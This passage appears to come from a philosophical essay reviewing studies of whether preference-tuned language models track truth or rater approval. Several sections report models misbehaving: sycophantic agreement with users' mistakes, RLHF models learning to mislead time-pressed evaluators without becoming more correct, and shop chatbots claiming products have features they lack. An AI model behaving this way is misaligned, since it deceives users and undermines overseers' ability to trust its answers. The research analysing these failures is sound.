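OpenAI's InstructGPT provided early evidence that preference tuning can make a model more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. They report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although elsewhere in the paper they call the improvement small but significant. But the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

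These questions are a better test than most because raters may share the misconceptions. If tuning had simply moved the model towards popular opinion, its answers should have got worse. But the training prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers and may have included few questions of this kind, so the raters may rarely have had a chance to reward a popular mistake.

InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks such as summarising a document, where an answer should use only the information supplied, it added invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check a summary against the document, so their approval depends more on accuracy than it does for a question about a foreign capital. The figures come from OpenAI's contractors, so they omit any inventions the contractors missed.

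Neither result isolates the effect of preference tuning. OpenAI had first trained InstructGPT on sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and that stage may account for some of the improvement over GPT-3.

### Ranking answers with an automatic check

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy case, judges rank answers only by truth. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ran a similar real experiment, except that software did the ranking. They used a language model to generate several short biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The software ranked the biography with the larger share of supported claims higher in each pair, and the researchers used DPO to tune a model on these rankings.

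The training set covered biographies of 296 people, and the test set covered biographies of 59 others. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and for its chat version, which Meta had tuned on human preferences. The last row is for a second ranking method that did not use Wikipedia.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Share correct |
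|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning on rankings | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Tuned on the Wikipedia ranking | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Tuned on the consistency ranking | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

The comparison with Meta's chat version is uneven, because Meta trained that model for general conversation and Tian and colleagues trained theirs to write biographies. An automatic check against Wikipedia also scored the finished biographies, so the model might have learned to exploit faults in the check. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the errors in a Llama 1 model's biographies, using the Wikipedia articles. By their count, tuning raised the share of correct claims from 58% to 85%. On medical questions, it rose from 66% to 84%.

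This is good evidence that preference tuning improves accuracy when the ratings closely match the facts. Comparing biographies of one person can't teach a model where someone else was born, so the tuning must have changed how the model used information from pre-training. That fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that tuning can select a state because of the information it carries, even if pre-training created the state.

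The consistency ranking shows why higher accuracy doesn't prove that tuning selected for accuracy. The software turned each claim into a question, asked a Llama 1 model the question 20 times and scored the claim by how often the model gave its most common answer. If the model always wrongly answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a claim about the capital would get the top score. Tuning on this ranking still made the biographies more accurate, presumably because the model is more consistent about things it has learned correctly. On a theory based on selection history, this tuning seems to have favoured states that carry information about the model's own consistency, with accuracy as a by-product.

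The Wikipedia ranking has a milder version of the same problem. It rewarded claims that Wikipedia supports, and the people who checked the results also relied on Wikipedia, so the experiment can't distinguish the facts from Wikipedia's account of them. More importantly for the argument from post-training, no rater took part in either ranking, so the experiment shows what preference tuning can do with accurate marks but not that human approval supplies them.

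Later work has increased the gains, but the size of the increase depends on how factuality is measured. *Mask-DPO* (2025) tuned a model with a modified form of DPO. The model scored 77.5% for factuality on one automatic check, against 56.8% for Tian and colleagues' method. On FactScore, which Tian and colleagues had used, the scores were 25.6% and 22.7%.

### Convincing falsehoods and corrections

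In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters choose when a false answer is persuasive. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they produced one answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and one that convincingly agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two answers in each pair.

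The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 model assigned to the misconception being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

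When the alternative was a bare reply such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence of how correctness affects the score, because the bare reply might have scored lower for explaining nothing.

The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so a false answer did not confirm anything they had said. If they chose a false answer, the most likely reasons are that they already shared the misconception or that the answer persuaded them. In either case, they would have approved the answer because they believed it, although in the second case the answer produced the belief.

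The experiment made rater errors more likely than they would be in ordinary training. The researchers told a model to deceive people, kept the best of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer, and told the crowdworkers not to look anything up. The results show that raters will sometimes reward a well-written falsehood, but not how often this happens when raters can check and the falsehoods are less polished.

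Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

When they instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. This difference is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which the direction of change depends on both the starting model and the reward.

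In another test, Sharma and colleagues attributed famous poems to the wrong poets and asked five AI assistants to analyze them. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake without correcting it, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly. A model that aimed at approval might behave this way, but so might one that had learned to accept whatever a question assumes.

### Approval of agreement when the user is right or wrong

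Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for its helpful and harmless assistant. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer won, although truthful answers also had an advantage. But users are often right, so agreement can be a good reason to prefer an answer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined whether people prefer answers that agree with them, separating valid claims from invalid ones. They used an AI judge to classify users' claims and score how far each answer agreed with them. The judge matched people's labels about 92% of the time. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The overall difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6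 in data from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which has annotators from five countries).

| Claim made by the user | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

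In Anthropic's data, raters favoured agreement much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was merely contested. We would expect this if raters reward agreement partly because they think the user is right. In the Chatbot Arena votes, however, agreement had its largest advantage when the claim was invalid. Moral claims are quite different from simple factual questions, but the contrast suggests that whether human feedback rewards accuracy depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to do.

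Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment in which an AI judge replaced the raters. For each of several values, such as empathy or supportiveness, they trained one copy of a small model on a scoring guide that emphasised the value and another on a guide that played it down. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the second. Only the scoring guide differed, so it probably caused the difference. But they had searched for values likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked values at random, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it.

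Their last experiment tested 14 finished models. Placing a profile of the user directly before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also increased agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The first result fits the idea that models use information about what a particular person wants to hear, but a general tendency to agree in personal conversations would explain all three results without any estimate of what the user believes.

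### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after RLHF. The models did two tasks: answering a two-choice question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. The questions had known answers and the programs had thorough tests, so the researchers could measure correctness without asking the evaluators.

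For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by writing simple tests.

In all three cases, RLHF raised approval but barely changed how often the model was right. The table also gives the false-positive rate, which is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

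| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes for a program. Even before RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers to the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The findings therefore apply best to tasks that raters don't have time to check. Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks, where both top ratings and misleading language increased after RLHF.

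In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. On the reading task, these models often chose the right answer but explained it badly, which left the evaluators unsure. The training method was the same, so the choice of reward probably explains why approval rose in one experiment and correctness in the other.

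For tasks like these, this result counts against the argument from post-training. If a model's states get their functions from their selection history, tuning that makes the model more convincing but no more accurate gives us little reason to say that those states acquired the function of tracking the right answers.

It also doesn't show that those states track what raters already believe. The raters were unfamiliar with the passages, so "raters will find this convincing" fits the results better than "raters believe p".

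The programming experiment further complicates the approval reading, because the reward there depended on whether a program passed two tests, which is a fact about the program and not anyone's opinion. A defender of the world-directed reading could say that tuning selected for tracking this fact, even though passing two simple tests is a poor guide to whether the program works.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

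Users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up often did so before they could know how its advice would turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on later ratings would produce a different model. They built a simulated shop in which a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The customer can't see the products' features and has to ask a chatbot, which can see them.

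Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had decided what to buy and found out whether it met their requirement. During training, a larger language model played both the customers and the raters. The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots and give ratings at both points.

| Result with human customers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
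|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for a product that fails to meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $500 scores 0.5. On average, customers of the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing, but until they learned the outcome, they rated it about as highly as customers of the second chatbot rated theirs.

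The later ratings bring training closer to Whyte's formula. A customer who wants an 8K television acts on what the chatbot tells her, and her desire is satisfied only if the television has that resolution. Unlike in standard RLHF, the result of her action affects the reward. The reward is still a form of approval, and we could say the model succeeds by pleasing the customer once she knows the outcome. But her rating now depends largely on the television's resolution, so her approval and the satisfaction of her desire would rarely diverge.

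The facts in this experiment were also unusually easy to obtain, because the chatbot was given a table of the products' features. It only had to report the table honestly and needed no knowledge of televisions from pre-training. In the human study, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot could wrongly discourage a customer from buying a suitable product without lowering that customer's second rating.

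Some evidence suggests the effect extends beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the models on TrustLLM, a benchmark that includes questions about made-up information. The average score on those questions was 0.44 before tuning, 0.43 after tuning on immediate ratings and 0.50 after tuning on later ratings. The improvement is modest, but the models were tuned only on the simulated shop.

### A test on shared misconceptions

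None of these experiments recorded what raters believed before they saw the answers. A more decisive experiment would record those beliefs first and check the facts independently. The researchers would then tune two copies of the same model on the same questions, rewarding one for true answers and the other for answers that fit the raters' beliefs. The questions would have to include some that the raters get wrong.

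The researchers couldn't safely infer raters' beliefs from their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If people will accept a choice they did not make, the choice is weak evidence of a settled opinion. Wu also corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy measure. The researchers would therefore need to check any reward model directly on questions where raters' beliefs differ from the truth.

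They would also need to test the tuned models on new questions. Suppose the raters think that the capitals of Australia, Turkey and Canada are Sydney, Istanbul and Toronto, and the second copy learns to give those answers. It might have learned to match the raters' beliefs, or just to name each country's most famous city. Asking for the capitals of Nigeria and the United States would help to distinguish these possibilities if the raters wrongly think Nigeria's capital is Lagos but know that the United States' is Washington. A model that matches their beliefs would answer Lagos and Washington, while one that names the most famous city would probably answer Lagos and New York.

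| What the model has learned to give | Answer for Nigeria | Answer for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The actual capital | Abuja | Washington |
| The capital according to the raters | Lagos | Washington |
| The most famous city | Lagos | New York |

If the second copy answered "Lagos" and "Washington", and did the same on many similar pairs, that would be good evidence that tuning had taught it to follow the raters' beliefs. If it answered "Abuja" and "Washington", it had probably learned the three rewarded mistakes as exceptions and still followed the facts elsewhere.

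## Studies of internal states before and after preference tuning

A test on shared misconceptions could show whether a tuned model's answers follow the facts or the raters' beliefs, but not how the network produces those answers. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital might lack the correct information, or it might have it and not use it. To find out which, researchers examine the network's internal activity and try altering it.

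### Reading a truth signal and testing whether the model uses it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that takes an activation and predicts something about the text, such as whether a sentence is true. The activation is the probe's only input, so the probe can only succeed if the activation carries the relevant information. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

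One way to find the weights is to give the model many true statements and many false ones, then subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) for true statements and (1, 3) for false ones. The weights would be (3, −1), which is the direction from the false average to the true one. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produced the activation (3, 2), its score would be 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7. The probe would classify the statement as true because 7 is higher than 5, the score of the point midway between the two averages.

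An activation can carry information that has no effect on the output, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Researchers test for use by changing the activation while the model runs. In the example, subtracting (3, −1) from the activation gives (0, 3), which scores −3. If this changes the model's answer from "true" to "false", and the same happens with many other statements, then its answers depend on something along that direction.

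This tests part of what Whyte's formula requires, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. A direction for "people accept this statement" could produce the same change.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

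- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads from the state is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way that a belief would guide it, to produce its output.

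Their reason for requiring accuracy is close to success semantics. They argue that if a model is worth crediting with beliefs, its true beliefs should help explain why it performs well.

Testing a probe on one kind of statement is not enough to show that it detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had achieved high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

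The same thing could happen with raters' beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to train and test probes on settled, unambiguous facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, including being "true and believed by most Westerners". A state that tracked raters' beliefs could therefore pass the accuracy test. It could also be uniform, since raters have beliefs about many subjects, and the model could certainly use it.

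Testing for coherence might help more, although Herrmann and Levinstein think a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass that test too. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and a state that tracked the probability of truth should give those two possibilities values that add up to 1. Hardly anyone believes either, so a state that tracked how many people believe each statement should give both a value near zero. Questions on which raters have no opinion could therefore be as useful as questions they get wrong.

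### Whether the truth direction survives post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pre-trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with their post-trained versions. For each, they found a truth direction by the subtraction method, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France".

The researchers then used the pre-trained model's direction to classify statements from the finished chat model's activations. The table gives the results for Llama. For each row's subject, they found the direction using only the other five subjects.

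| Subject of the statements | Accuracy with the chat model's own direction | Accuracy with the pre-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish-English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The two directions also worked about equally well for changing the chat model's answers. Du and colleagues measured how far adding or subtracting a direction moved the chat model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible shift. For statements about cities, the chat model's own direction achieved 0.88 and the pre-trained model's 0.90. The difference was at most 0.04 on every subject.

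These results support accuracy, some uniformity and at least a narrow form of use. The use is narrow because the only behaviour tested was labelling statements as true or false, and a model could use a state for that task without relying on it when advising a customer.

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and researchers can find a direction for refusal in much the same way as one for truth. When Du and colleagues added the Llama chat model's own refusal direction, the model refused every harmless request in the test. When they added the pre-trained model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8%. Their method can therefore detect when later training changes a direction, and training doesn't seem to have changed the one for truth.

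The experiment by Du and colleagues doesn't isolate preference tuning. Llama's chat version had been through several kinds of training. The intermediate version they tested had learned only from sample answers, and it was another group's adaptation of the same pre-trained model. The experiment therefore can't show that human comparisons caused the difference between the two versions. But if the chat version's whole training sequence left the truth direction nearly unchanged, preference tuning probably did not create it.

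### What survival implies about the source of content

If a model has a truth direction before preference tuning, the tuning may be reusing a state that pre-training built. That would fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training, but would make it harder to claim that preference tuning gave the state its content.

The state's survival is weak evidence for the reply that tuning maintained it because it helped the model give accurate answers. The penalty in the RLHF objective keeps the model close to where it started, so a state could survive even if it did not improve the model's answers. The two-copy experiment on shared misconceptions would be a better test. If the truth direction survived equally well in both copies, rewards for accuracy would not explain its survival. If it weakened only in the copy rewarded for matching raters' beliefs, that would support the claim that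 rewards for accuracy help maintain it.

The result also creates a difficulty for the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs. The direction found before tuning can still be used to read and control the tuned model, though we might expect a redirected state to work differently. But if content depends on selection history, it can change without any change in the parameters, as in the Lucky Pre-Training case. People also generally believe the facts that Du and colleagues tested, so a direction that tracked human beliefs both before and after tuning would have produced the same results.

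Later training somewhat changed how the models represented facts. When Du and colleagues copied activations for true statements from the pre-trained models into the later ones, the answer almost always moved towards "TRUE", as it did with the later models' own activations. Copying activations from the later models into the pre-trained ones often failed. They conclude that the old representations still work but that later training also develops new ones. The case that preference tuning determines content might therefore be stronger for some of the new states than for the old truth direction.

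### The gap between a model's estimate and its claims

A model can keep an accurate estimate of the facts and stop reporting it. *Machine Bullshit* examines this possibility in the chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained in their simulated shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The paper measures this indifference with a Bullshit Index:

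index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. The value of y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The correlation r is:

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the average p for the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

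Suppose a model gives four statements the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it instead asserts the first and third and denies the others, r falls to about 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A consistent liar who denied the first two and asserted the others would also score 0.01, because the lies would still depend on what the liar took to be true.

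The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. A second experiment varied whether the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest of three products had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B said that the product had the feature.

| The chatbot's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
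|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

*Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about what was true. This supports the distinction between a model's internal states and its sentences. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution but assigns that claim a low probability when asked separately, the false sentence is weak evidence that the chatbot has a false belief.

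But the paper measures internal belief by the probability of the first token of an answer, which is an output and not a probe of the activations. RLHF could also have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions. A high index also doesn't show what the claims depend on instead of the truth. The chatbot might have estimated what each customer wanted to hear, or it might have learned to say that products have whatever feature a customer mentions. The second explanation doesn't require the chatbot to represent anyone's wishes, and it fits the table well.

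### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied what happens inside a model when a user states a wrong opinion. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, either alone or after an incorrect opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

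Wang and colleagues followed the process through the layers with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. This shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The correct answer pulled ahead in later layers when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and was dominant by about layer 19.

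When the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, although the paper's title suggests that it settles on the truth and then suppresses it. The logit lens reads only the answer the model is preparing, so information about the correct answer may still have been present elsewhere in the activation, where a truth probe might find it.

They also copied activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, copying an activation from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last layer. Changing an activation so late comes close to replacing the answer itself, so it reveals little about what produced the answer.

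Two results fit deference to the listener better than they fit learning from testimony. A defender of the world-directed reading could say that the models treated the user's opinion as evidence about the facts, which people often do and which can be sensible. A professor's opinion should then count for more than a beginner's, but claims of expertise changed any model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%. The models also agreed more when the opinion came from the user ("I believe") than when it came from someone else ("they believe"), by 13.6% on average.

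Neither result shows that preference tuning caused the deference. Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) appear to be pre-trained models with no chat tuning, and even these chose the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. A pre-trained model might repeat the letter of the user's answer because it has just appeared in the text, without any tendency to seek approval.

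### Agreement, truth and praise as separate directions

A chat model gives the same kind of answer when it agrees with a user's true statement as when it agrees with a false one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two cases differ internally, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model could answer correctly when no user expressed a view. They found separate internal directions for agreeing with a true claim, agreeing with a false claim and praising the user.

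In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first and then whether the statement it agrees with is true. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both.

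Interventions gave similar results. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers, while the largest effect on the other two behaviours averaged about 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and had a larger side effect of 7.9 points.

The intervention results for agreement are weaker evidence than they look, because one general tendency to agree could explain them. Before the intervention, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A direction that simply made it agree more would therefore raise false agreement but could not raise true agreement. Subtracting the direction for true agreement lowered true agreement, but false agreement could barely fall because it was already near zero.

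A harder test largely avoids this problem. On questions adapted from TruthfulQA, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with misinformation from the user, and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Adding the direction for false agreement affected false agreement 4.5 times as much as true agreement, while adding the direction for true agreement affected true agreement 2.9 times as much as false agreement. These effects are less selective, but they are better evidence that agreement and truth are partly separable inside the model.

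The separate direction for praise is also relevant to the approval reading. If a model handles appeals to a rater's beliefs separately from appeals to her tastes, then a single state with the content "raters will like this answer" probably doesn't produce both kinds of behaviour.

How separate such states are may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, where no answer is objectively right. Their representations were more unified in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B.

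### A mixed hypothesis

We need not assign the same kind of content to every state in a model. Some states might track the world and others the user, with later layers combining them into an answer. A model could then have one state that represents Australia's capital as Canberra and another that represents the user's belief that it is Sydney, and answer "Sydney" because the second state had more influence.

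This would make sense even if the model aimed only at approval. Tracking the facts can help it please the raters who know them or look them up, and also tracking a user's opinion can help it please a user who is mistaken. Training for approval could therefore favour both kinds of state.

The evidence for internal states that track the world is stronger and more direct than the evidence for states that track the audience. Du and colleagues found a truth direction that later training left mostly intact, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a model distinguishes true agreement from false agreement. Wang and colleagues showed that answers depend on whose opinion the prompt contains, but a habit of repeating statements that begin with "I believe" could have the same effect.

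A stronger test would look for both states in a model that agrees with its users' mistakes:

- If researchers changed the state for the user's belief from Sydney to Canberra, the model should stop answering "Sydney", even though the user's words were the same.
- If they changed the state for the actual capital, its answer to a user who had expressed an opinion should stay the same, but its answer to a user with no stated opinion should change.

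If both predictions held for many subjects, a simple habit of repeating the user would be a poor explanation.

But the audience in this test is the user, while the approval reading concerns the raters who judged answers during training. If a user asks for Australia's capital without giving an opinion, there is no stated belief for the model to track. The model might then rely on an internal state that represents the facts, or on one that represents what people like the raters usually believe. Experiments in which the user states an opinion can't distinguish these two possibilities.

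### Labels that are human judgements

To find a truth direction, researchers need statements that people have labelled true or false. If the statements cover only facts that everyone knows, the labels can't distinguish truth from common belief, just as they couldn't distinguish the translator from the simulator in Christiano and colleagues' work.

Probes of Othello-GPT avoid this problem because the record of moves determines the correct labels, regardless of what anyone thinks. For capital cities, researchers have to rely on records that people made. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that the Othello-GPT probes identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%.

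Researchers can separate facts from the beliefs of a particular group, for example by finding a truth direction using facts that raters know, then testing it on statements that the raters get wrong. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scored as false even though most raters believed it, the direction would not be tracking those raters' beliefs. If it scored as true, the direction might be tracking popular opinion, but the model might also have learned the mistake itself. Researchers would need to test many misconceptions, including some that the model answers correctly when nobody has expressed a view.

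Even a good result would leave another explanation open. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* warns that a match between a model's states and the world can be a by-product of a match with something else that explains the model's behaviour more directly. A direction that scored "Sydney" as false might track what is written about capitals in reference works. That would count against the claim that the model represents the world, but it would not support the approval reading, because the raters in this case disagree with those works.
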